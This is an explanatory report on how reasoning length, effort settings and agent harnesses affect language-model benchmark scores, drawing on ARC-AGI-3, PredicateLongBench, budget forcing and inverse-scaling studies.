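In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the solver receives all the evidence at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, it has to gather the evidence by playing a game. At each step, the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. To test whether touching a yellow square opens a door, for example, the agent has to move there and see what happens.

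Each such experiment counts against the score, because the official metric compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. Thinking longer before each move can therefore raise an agent's score if it lets the agent learn the rules from fewer moves.

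The games were very hard for the models of early 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported scores below 1% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores for OpenAI's next model and the cost of each full run.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its task, runs its tools and controls what information is kept between steps. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

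| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With both harnesses, the cost fell as effort rose. ARC Prize explains that at higher effort Astra finished games in fewer actions, so it made fewer requests and used fewer tokens in total. In a task with many steps, the effort setting controls how much the model thinks at each step, so a higher setting can raise accuracy while reducing the total tokens used.

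Astra also learned the games quickly, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves.

### Memory between steps

OpenAI had already investigated the effect of memory in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to two features of the official harness:

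- After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step.
- When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model also lost early observations.

OpenAI replaced these with settings it uses in its own products. The model kept its earlier reasoning, and when the conversation grew too long, the software condensed the history into a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

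The model thought less before each action because it could build on what it had already worked out, and it followed more coherent strategies. Ruling out a hypothesis helps an agent only if it remembers doing so. Otherwise, it uses many of its tokens to repeat the same inferences. The result is therefore evidence against treating token count as a measure of useful reasoning.

The sixfold saving excludes input tokens, and a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has more text to read at every step. The Astra results suggest that this doesn't cancel the saving, since the provider adapter was cheaper in dollars at all four effort settings. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that, on games Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

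Constantin also points to a run that used the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it did at maximum effort with the standard harness. If that setting leaves almost no hidden reasoning to preserve, much of the adapter's benefit must come from keeping a better record of the game itself.

In a widely repeated comparison, Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, and changing only the harness raised its score at maximum effort to 98.6%. The total gain can't be divided into fixed shares for the model and the harness, because the effect of a harness depends on the model. For Astra at medium effort, the adapter added 60 points.

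Readers could make the same mistake with ARC Prize's own list of results. It shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 100% for GPT-6.2 without naming the harness, although the second score also comes from an adapter. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, so the choice of harness can also affect which model ranks first.

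OpenAI argues that benchmarks should use the settings that customers use. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize chose a generic harness because a simple one makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. A score with this harness partly measures how well a model chooses what to write down for itself, while an adapter score is a better guide to how the model will perform in a product that manages its memory.

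### Fitting the system to the benchmark

Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write the rules of each game as a program. The harness tests the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the model revises the program when they fail. Once the predictions hold, the agent can plan its moves by running the program, without using any actions in the game. This is similar to Hypothesis Search, except that the agent also chooses which evidence to collect.

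On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, 38.3% in OpenAI's improved setup and 13.3% with the standard harness, with the same model weights in all three cases. Selection helped Schema's score somewhat. The researchers first ran each game at the second-highest effort setting. If a game scored below 80, they reran it at maximum effort and kept the better result, so the rerun could raise the score but not lower it.

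Schema also uses a lot of tokens. The Strands Agents team, which builds a toolkit for AI agents, uses a simpler method that stores the full history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. The team reports that research on this method found similar ARC-AGI-3 scores with a sixth to a quarter of the billed tokens that Schema and another specialized harness needed. Frieder's contest entry likewise keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and it scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single graphics card.

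Some of these methods may not transfer to other tasks. ARC Prize observed in 2025 that the refinement harnesses it had seen were domain-specific. Poetiq acknowledged that its ARC solver is specialized, but said the larger system that produced it is meant for general use.

Programs designed for ARC can solve some of its puzzles without a language model. A 2020 program that searched through hand-chosen grid operations solved 43 of the 100 puzzles in the Hypothesis Search experiment, 13 more than GPT-4 with its condensed hypotheses. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a search program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. Neither program uses any tokens, so their scores come from search and from knowledge of grid puzzles that people built in.

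Training data can have a similar effect that is harder to detect. ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with prompts that contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC assigns to those numbers. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data had included a lot of ARC material, but couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score. The same uncertainty applies to comparisons between old and new models, including the 200,000-fold fall in cost since o3-preview. It affects comparisons of one model at different budgets less, because the model has the same knowledge of ARC in every run.

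## Longer reasoning by models trained to reason

The loops and harnesses described so far run in software around a model. A reasoning model does much of the same work inside a single chain of thought, where it can propose a solution, check it and return to an earlier step. Reinforcement learning trains it to do this, and similar training lets developers offer a choice of how long it reasons.

### How training produces long chains of thought

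*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the best-known published recipe, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model in January 2025. The model attempts math and programming problems, and software checks the results, for example by comparing a final number with the correct one or running tests on a program. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek also rewarded answers in the right format, but not the reasoning itself. It tried using the intermediate steps in training and found that this didn't help.

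A reward for correct answers can still teach a model to check its work. DeepSeek's training method has the model write a group of answers to the same problem. As Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, explain, each answer then gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

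Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem. Four include a check of the result, and three of those are correct. Of the 12 without a check, three are correct. The average reward is 6/16, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The answers with a check average +0.77 and the others −0.26. Training therefore makes checks more common, even though the software doesn't test for them. Raschka reports that R1 learned from rewards for the final output alone to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct itself.

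If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore requires problems that the model solves only some of the time. The formula also gives equal credit to every token in a correct answer, including tokens that contributed nothing, so a reward for correctness alone does little to keep reasoning short.

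Tarunokusumo and Cunha added a reward for brevity when they trained a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A correct answer earns e^(−αz), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.5, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average earns 0.61, and one that is one standard deviation shorter earns 1.65. Wrong or unfinished answers lose a point. The model's answers kept reaching the length limit for the first 2,000 training steps, then shrank to about 350 tokens. Reinforcement learning can therefore shorten reasoning as well as lengthen it, depending on what the developer rewards.

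### How effort settings work

A developer can train one model to reason at several levels of effort in the same way. Each training prompt includes an effort level, and the length penalty or token limit changes with it, so the model learns to associate each level with a typical amount of reasoning. Leading companies publish few details of how they do this. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the setting is a short line in the prompt, such as "Reasoning: high", and the model's weights are the same at every level.

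Other systems take a token allowance instead of a named level. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the "high" setting was an allowance of 12,000 thinking tokens, and "none" was zero. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Jain and Velingker chose a named level, and the model determined how much to write. An allowance is a maximum, so a model may stop well before reaching it.

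A setting can also change more than the length of the reasoning. According to Raschka, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, each with five or six settings. The Ultra setting uses about as much effort as the Max setting, but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

### Comparing effort settings

To measure the effect of extra reasoning, an experiment has to vary how much a model reasons on the same problems. Models tend to write more on harder problems, so their long answers can be less accurate than their short ones even if the extra tokens help.

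The simplest way to vary how long a model reasons is to change its effort setting, as Jain and Velingker did on their benchmark, PredicateLongBench. Its tasks are easy to describe but require a search through a very long text. In the basic task, the model receives about 26,000 random eight-letter strings (roughly 128,000 tokens) and has to find the only five consecutive strings that are in alphabetical order. The table shows accuracy with no reasoning and with high effort, when output was limited to about 16,000 tokens.

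| Task | Opus 4.6, none | Opus 4.6, high | GPT-5.4, none | GPT-5.4, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strings in alphabetical order | 25% | 97% | 2% | 62% |
| Same, with eight near misses close to the target | 30% | 98% | 5% | 70% |
| Same, with eight near misses scattered through the text | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Longest run in alphabetical order | 5% | 23% | 0% | 12% |
| All runs of five strings that match given letter patterns | 90% | 99% | 93% | 93% |

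Reasoning made a very large difference on the basic task but none for GPT-5.4 on the letter patterns, where each string can be judged separately. Near misses, which are runs of five strings with two of them swapped, did no harm when they were close to the target, but the same number scattered through the text made the task almost impossible at either setting. When the models answered wrongly, the first string was always wrong, which suggests that they failed to find the target rather than to copy it.

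This kind of comparison measures what a user gets by changing the setting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model may also change its strategy at high effort. The named levels are too coarse to give a detailed curve. Higher effort doesn't always help. In the coverage tests by Hariri and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b did hardly better on a single attempt at high effort than at medium, and on the basic task here, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43% at high effort and 45% at low.

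### Limiting the length of the output

Varying the limit on output length gives a finer curve of accuracy against tokens. Jain and Velingker ran GPT-5.4 at high effort with a limit of 128,000 output tokens, including reasoning. They calculated accuracy under smaller limits from the same responses, counting any that exceeded the limit as wrong. On the basic task, accuracy rose from 62% at a limit of 16,000 tokens to 92% at 128,000, an average of ten points per doubling. Accuracy on the longest-run task also rose a great deal but stayed well below that on the basic task. On the task with scattered near misses, raising the limit eightfold made almost no difference.

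A curve made this way can never fall, because a correct response that fits within 16,000 tokens also fits within every larger limit. The method therefore can't reveal when more reasoning leads a model away from the right answer. It also doesn't measure how many tokens the model needed. GPT-5.4 was working under the larger limit and might have solved more of the problems within 16,000 tokens if the researchers had told it to finish sooner.

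With 16,000 output tokens, GPT-5.4 could have copied only about an eighth of the list, yet it found the target 62% of the time. Much of the search must have taken place in the computation that produces each token, without appearing in the text. That may help explain why the number of strings affects accuracy so much. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, so that 60,000 of them fit into the same 128,000 input tokens, accuracy with the largest output limit fell from 92% to 10%.

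Running out of tokens was the main cause of failure, but a larger limit didn't always fix it. The researchers raised Opus's limit to 64,000 tokens on five problems where it had run out. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer. The reasoning of the open models, which researchers can read in full, shows that they sometimes reached the right part of the list and then wrote the same line over and over.

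### Forcing a model to continue or stop

Researchers can also intervene while the model is reasoning. The 2025 project s1 introduced a method called budget forcing, which Tarunokusumo and Cunha explain and test. If the model is about to finish too early, software adds the word "Wait" to its reasoning so that it continues. If the model exceeds its budget, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. In one example, a model works out 2 + 3 × (4 − 2) as 10. After "Wait" is added, it corrects its mistake of adding before multiplying and gets 8. The s1 researchers had first trained their model on about 1,000 worked solutions, which included corrections of this kind.

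Budget forcing gives better evidence about whether the length of reasoning affects accuracy than comparing answers that happened to be long or short, because the experimenter controls the length directly. But adding "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, much like the question "Are you sure?", which made Llama-3-8B abandon correct answers in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Forcing the model to stop may interrupt a calculation it was about to finish.

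The experiment by Tarunokusumo and Cunha shows how much interruptions can matter. They tested three versions of their Qwen model on GSM8K, allowing each between 1 and 16 reasoning steps of 256 tokens. One was the original model, another had trained on 525 of the s1 solutions, and the third had reinforcement learning as well. The version trained only on the solutions had learned to write at length, and 75% of its responses hit the limit with one step and 85% with 16. It was less accurate than the version with reinforcement learning at each of these budgets. However, when both could use up to 32,000 tokens without interruptions, the two were about equally accurate.

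So the wordier model's low scores at small budgets came largely from the interruptions, and they are weak evidence of which problems it could solve. Reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to finish in time, and it reduced token use by 42% compared with training on the solutions alone. Neither version scored above about 70%, which the researchers attribute to the model's small size.

### Cutting one chain of thought at several points

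Random differences between runs can hide the effect of reasoning length. Researchers can avoid this by generating one long chain of thought, cutting it off at several points, and asking the model to answer from the reasoning up to each point. In November 2026, Wu, Yuan and colleagues did this in *LLM Complexity* with five open models of 20 to 253 billion parameters. The models solved 12 kinds of standard computing problems without tools, such as sorting a list or finding four numbers with a given sum. The lists had 10 to 100 elements, and there were 32 problems for each list length. For every problem, the model wrote 16,000 tokens of reasoning, which the researchers cut off at points from 1,000 tokens upward.

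Apart from randomness in the final answer, any difference between the answers at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens must come from the text in between, so comparing them shows when a solution becomes available to the model. But the model would write a different chain for a 4,000-token budget than for a 16,000-token one. The longer chain might start with a slow, systematic method that produces nothing useful until late, so the curve probably underestimates what the model could achieve with a small budget.

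If a model stopped before 16,000 tokens, Wu and colleagues asked it to check its reasoning for errors and continue. When asked to find four numbers with a given sum, the models normally wrote about 2,000 tokens, so most of each chain came from repeated requests for review. Beyond 2,000 tokens, the curve therefore measures revision more than a longer first attempt.

The amount of reasoning had little to do with how hard the problems are for a conventional computer. In the following table, n is the length of the list, and the middle column shows how the worst-case number of steps for a standard algorithm grows with n.

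| Problem | Worst-case steps | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Find four numbers with a given sum | n³ | 1,968 |
| Find any subset with a given sum | 2ⁿ | 3,508 |
| Find the stretch of the list with the largest sum | n | 4,411 |
| Sort the list | n log n | 5,466 |
| Pack items of the greatest value under a weight limit | n × weight limit | 12,421 |

Across all 12 problems, the rank correlation between worst-case steps and tokens was between 0.01 and 0.21, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues explain that a model can often guess a promising subset without searching through them all, while sorting requires a long answer that a single mistake makes wrong. For lists of 80 numbers, the largest model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on finding a subset, although no known algorithm solves every large subset problem quickly.

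The researchers summarize each curve with one score, the area above it when tokens are on a logarithmic axis. The score is 0 if the model is always right from 1,000 tokens on and 1 if it never succeeds. Suppose accuracy is 20% at 1,000 tokens, 60% at 4,000 and 80% at 16,000. Accuracy then averages 40% over the first half of the axis and 70% over the second, or 55% overall, so the score is 0.45.

Different models ranked the problems similarly on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.83. Counting the tokens each model wrote gave 0.84, so the more elaborate measure did not improve agreement between models. It was more consistent, however, when the wording of the prompt changed. On 200 problems from a separate math collection, the measure had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.00) with labels meant to approximate difficulty for people. A problem that looks hard to a person may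 therefore need little reasoning from a model, and vice versa.

### A minimum length for each problem

These curves average over many problems, and a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual ones. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, propose that each problem has a "token complexity", a minimum length below which a given model fails and above which it succeeds. If τ is this minimum, their hypothesis is

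the answer is correct if, and only if, its length is at least τ.

They tested the idea on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models from 2024, none of which had the training in long reasoning described above. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three math benchmarks under 31 prompts, with instructions such as to think step by step, use at most a certain number of words, write only numbers, or respond in Chinese. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on college-level math questions.

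| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 10 | 42% |
| Use only bullet points | 185 | 75% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Respond in Chinese | 326 | 75% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |

Most of the gain came from the first 200 tokens. Lee and colleagues found that nearly all the prompts lay on one curve of accuracy against length, and concluded that length matters far more than style. The fit isn't perfect, as the ungrammatical answers were both shorter and more accurate than the Chinese ones. They also expect the rule to hold only for informative text, which agrees with the earlier experiment in which rows of dots didn't help.

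For each question, they then chose the value of τ that best separated the correct answers from the wrong ones. On one question, τ was about 53 tokens and misclassified the answers to only two of the 31 prompts. The thresholds classified between 90% and 97% of all answers correctly. To predict a prompt's accuracy on a whole benchmark, the researchers counted the questions on which its answer was longer than that question's τ. The average error was between 1.4% and 6.3%, which they summarize as within 6%. These errors are relative, so at an accuracy of 80%, a 6% error is about five percentage points.

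The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Lee and colleagues estimated the thresholds from the same 31 answers they then predicted. A test on new prompts would be more convincing. Many questions also fit the hypothesis automatically. If a model solves a question under every prompt, any threshold below the length of its shortest answer fits. If it never solves the question, they set the threshold τ to infinity.

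The hypothesis offers a simple explanation for the shape of the curves. If every answer has the same length L, accuracy equals the share of questions with τ at or below L. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis between 100 and 100,000 tokens. Each tenfold increase in length then lets the model solve another third of the questions, so accuracy rises in a straight line on that axis. In this case, the area measured by Wu and colleagues is the average position of τ on the logarithmic axis. A problem type with τ = 4,000 would score 0.5, because 4,000 is halfway between 1,000 and 16,000 on that axis.

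A sharp threshold is probably too simple a description of reasoning models. At one effort setting, a model can solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others, even when it writes a lot each time, as the failures of Opus on PredicateLongBench show. A better description is a probability of success that rises with length over some range and may later level off or fall. Failure at the largest budget also doesn't show whether a model needs a much larger budget or would fail at any budget. GPT-5.4, which had scattered near misses, might need a million tokens, or no amount might be enough.

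### Beyond the budget used in training

The benefit of a million-token budget may depend on how long the model's chains of thought were in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes gains up to the amount of compute per task that a model used in training from gains beyond it, which he calls compute extrapolation. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens per problem during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy would keep rising between 100,000 and a million tokens only with compute extrapolation.

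The distinction applies to methods a model learns in training, such as writing a longer chain of thought or coordinating more agents. Majority voting isn't one of them, because software applies it from outside the model.

Tillman defines N as the compute per task below which 99% of all training compute was spent, because a boundary set by the single longest training task would be too sensitive to exceptions. For example, if a million tasks use 10¹⁷ FLOPs each and one uses 10²¹, the larger task accounts for just under 1% of the total, and N stays at 10¹⁷. He considers the exact percentage unimportant, as long as the model did almost all its learning below N.

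He then describes extrapolation by two quantities. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the earlier trend. If f is a curve fitted to performance below N, the slope at a larger amount of compute C is the number p for which

performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N)).

A slope of 1 means the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute adds no accuracy. In an invented example, N corresponds to 100,000 tokens and accuracy had been rising by ten points per tenfold increase.

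| Tokens per problem | Old trend | Measured accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60% | 60% | – |
| 1 million | 70% | 65% | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 80% | 68% | 0.4 |
| 100 million | 90% | 68% | 0.27 |

Accuracy stops rising at 10 million tokens, so the ceiling is 100 times N. Tillman thinks real ceilings may often be between 1,000 and a million times N, or may not exist. He expects higher ceilings on tasks where a model can recognize partial progress, such as math and hacking. He also expects better management of long contexts and teams of agents to raise them further.

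He thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate, and that companies began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders have trouble checking this because they don't know how much compute companies used to train on each task. For example, GPT-5.4 rose from 62% to 92% between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens. The curve would look the same whether OpenAI trained the model on many chains of that length, which would make the rise ordinary scaling, or on much shorter chains, which would make it extrapolation.

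Evidence from a wider range of models is consistent with Tillman's account but doesn't establish it. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance leveled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined, and that this number grew over time. Either better extrapolation or training on longer tasks, which raises N itself, could explain that growth. The gain per token showed no consistent trend.

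The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on hacking tasks, where Tillman expects extrapolation to work well, rose steadily with the compute budget per task. About 8% of the tasks in its narrow cybersecurity set were solvable only with a larger budget. These results show that large budgets are useful, but without N we can't tell how far the models went beyond their training.

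Runs with very large budgets also tend to mix several methods. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, reached their largest budget by running many revision loops rather than extending a single chain of thought. To measure extrapolation, a developer would have to extend one learned method far beyond N and publish both the curve and the training distribution.

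## When extra reasoning fails, and how to set the amount

Models waste some of their reasoning, and on some tasks they do worse when they reason for longer. But the most obvious evidence for this is misleading.

### Hard problems and long answers

A reasoning model's longer answers tend to be wrong more often. In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on 121 competition problems that ask for an object with certain properties, such as a matrix with zeros on its diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. For OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, accuracy fell steadily as the number of output tokens rose.

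This doesn't mean the extra tokens did harm, because models also write more on hard problems. In the invented example below, writing more helps on both easy and hard problems, yet long answers are right less often overall.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard problems | 4 of 20 right (20%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) |
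| All problems | 76 of 100 right (76%) | 51 of 100 right (51%) |

Response length can also reflect how a test works. In the same experiment, o1 was an exception to the general decline, with about 35% of its answers correct when it used around 40,000 tokens. If the software couldn't read an answer, it sent the model the reason and allowed up to two corrections. Balunović and colleagues found that the exception came from answers o1 had fixed after this feedback, so these responses were long partly because the model could try again.

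Running the same problems at several token budgets separates the effect of reasoning length from that of problem difficulty. Comparing a model's short and long attempts at a single problem isn't enough, since an attempt may be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to repair it.

### Overthinking on easy problems

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the reasoning in early models like o1 was unnecessary. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, these models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional ones. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer within 39 tokens and then wrote 862 more. Its response contained 13 solutions, including one in binary and one in Roman numerals.

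The next table compares DeepSeek-R1 with Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, on three sets of math problems. ASDIV contains elementary-school problems. The numbers in parentheses are average tokens per response.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 95.6% (166) | 97.1% (845) |
| GSM8K | 92.6% (220) | 96.4% (1,056) |
| MATH-500 | 75.4% (553) | 96.4% (2,704) |

R1 generated about five times as many tokens as the other model on all three benchmarks, but its lead ranged from 1.5 points on the easiest to 21 on the hardest. Not all of that lead comes from the extra tokens, since the two models also differ in size and training.

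Chen and colleagues divided each response into separate solutions, each with its own explicit answer. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases, and it generally took less than 60% of the tokens. Responses got longer as problems got harder, but the models wrote more separate solutions to easy problems. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.9 on the two hardest.

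These figures overstate the waste somewhat. The researchers count every token after the first correct answer as unnecessary, but the model wasn't told that the answer was correct, and it used some of those tokens to check. In the remaining cases (up to 8%), the first correct answer came in a later solution, so continuing could add several points of accuracy. Still, much of the extra text was avoidable, since training QwQ on its own more efficient responses cut its output on MATH-500 by 48.6% without losing accuracy.

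### Lower accuracy with more reasoning

Overthinking on easy problems wastes tokens but usually leaves the answer right. In inverse scaling, accuracy on the same problems falls as the model reasons for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes several tasks that produce this effect in reasoning models. One type of question asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and adds an irrelevant probability. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. When predicting students' grades, some models switched from a sensible predictor to irrelevant ones with more reasoning, and worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The tasks were designed to reveal failures, so the results show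 that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is.

A November 2026 test found that extra reasoning had opposite effects on two newer models. In *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model gets seven images from inside a simulated physical apparatus and must identify which outside controls someone operated in each of six steps. An answer counts only if all six steps are right. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 15.5% to 8.0%.

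For Gemini this is a fall from 31 correct answers to 16, which is more than chance would usually produce. Lin and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that greater effort may draw attention to more details in the images without helping the model interpret them correctly. They also kept the initial limit on output tokens the same at both settings, so a model that reasoned for longer had less room left for its answer, although the software could make a further request to complete it. Results for individual devices are much less certain because there were only ten questions per device. Sol's fall from 70% to 50% on one optical apparatus is a difference of two answers.

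In real-time tasks, reasoning can also fail because it takes time. In *LOLPlay*, Yu (2026) had three models play the video game *League of Legends* from screenshots, using a mouse and keyboard. The game kept running while the models reasoned. At each of three effort settings, each model attempted 36 tasks, such as reaching a certain level or buying an item within a few minutes.

| Model and effort | Tasks completed | Seconds per response | Responses per run |
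|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 9 | 7.5 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 9 | 8.4 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 6 | 16.7 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 5 | 8.9 | 43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 4 | 11.4 | 33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4 | 10.3 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, low | 2 | 2.8 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, medium | 1 | 3.1 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, high | 0 | 4.7 | 77 |

High effort never beat low effort. Delay can cause trouble, as it did in one run with Astra at medium effort. Astra took 145 seconds to respond to a screenshot of its character in a fight. By then the character had died, and an inactivity warning covered part of the screen. Astra clicked a spot that had been part of the fight but was now inside the warning.

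But Yu doesn't claim to have isolated delay as the cause. Sol responded faster at high effort than at medium and completed the same number of tasks. DeepSeek's model was the fastest and did worst, partly because it often clicked in the wrong place. The differences are also small, at most three tasks out of 36. Pausing the game while the model reasons would test this explanation directly. In ARC-AGI-3, where nothing changes until the agent acts, Astra finished games in fewer actions at higher effort.

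Even when extra reasoning raises accuracy, a model may use it to do more of the same instead of finding a better method. In *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to learn what 28 software tools do when their names are meaningless codes. In one version, some codes swap functions between tasks. If the code that used to read files now lists folders, the agent should next try the code that used to list folders. Following this chain eventually leads to the new code for reading files. The agents had recorded what each code did, but they tried one tool after another or kept repeating outdated assumptions instead of following the chain. Toh and colleagues report that higher effort used many more tokens and raised completion rates through more exhaustive search rather than this kind of deduction.

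### The same tasks at every effort setting

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough comparison of effort settings so far. The researchers tested eight models on four benchmarks, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed. At each setting, they ran each of 30 AIME problems ten times, each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions four times, and each agent task once. The agent tasks were 89 from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a command line, and 44 from SWE-Bench Pro, which involves changes to real software projects.

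The table gives accuracy at the lowest setting with reasoning turned on and at the highest setting tested. For the OpenAI models, the researchers left out the "max" setting because of its price.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
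| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 65.3% → 87.9% | 31.5% → 37.1% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 84.2% → 94.3% | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |

Higher effort usually raised average accuracy, especially where it started low, but models also failed some tasks at a higher setting that they had solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models lost at least one task this way between its lowest and highest settings. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to "extra high", it solved five new tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Models also lost tasks when their totals rose. On GPQA, Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 16 more questions overall at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low effort.

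This doesn't prove that more effort makes any particular task harder for a model. Suppose a model solves 20 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks half the time and always gets the same result on the rest. A second run at the same setting would lose five tasks and gain five on average. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and, to check it, analyzed published results from DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, gained seven tasks and lost twelve going from "high" to "extra high". But they describe the rate of such reversals as comparable to chance and don't present them as real declines in a model's ability.

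Benchmark rules may explain some of the other losses. Terminal-Bench has a time limit for each task, which slow reasoning can exceed. On SWE-Bench Pro, a correct solution that cost more than $5 counted as a failure. These are real failures for a user with the same limits, but they don't show that the reasoning got worse.

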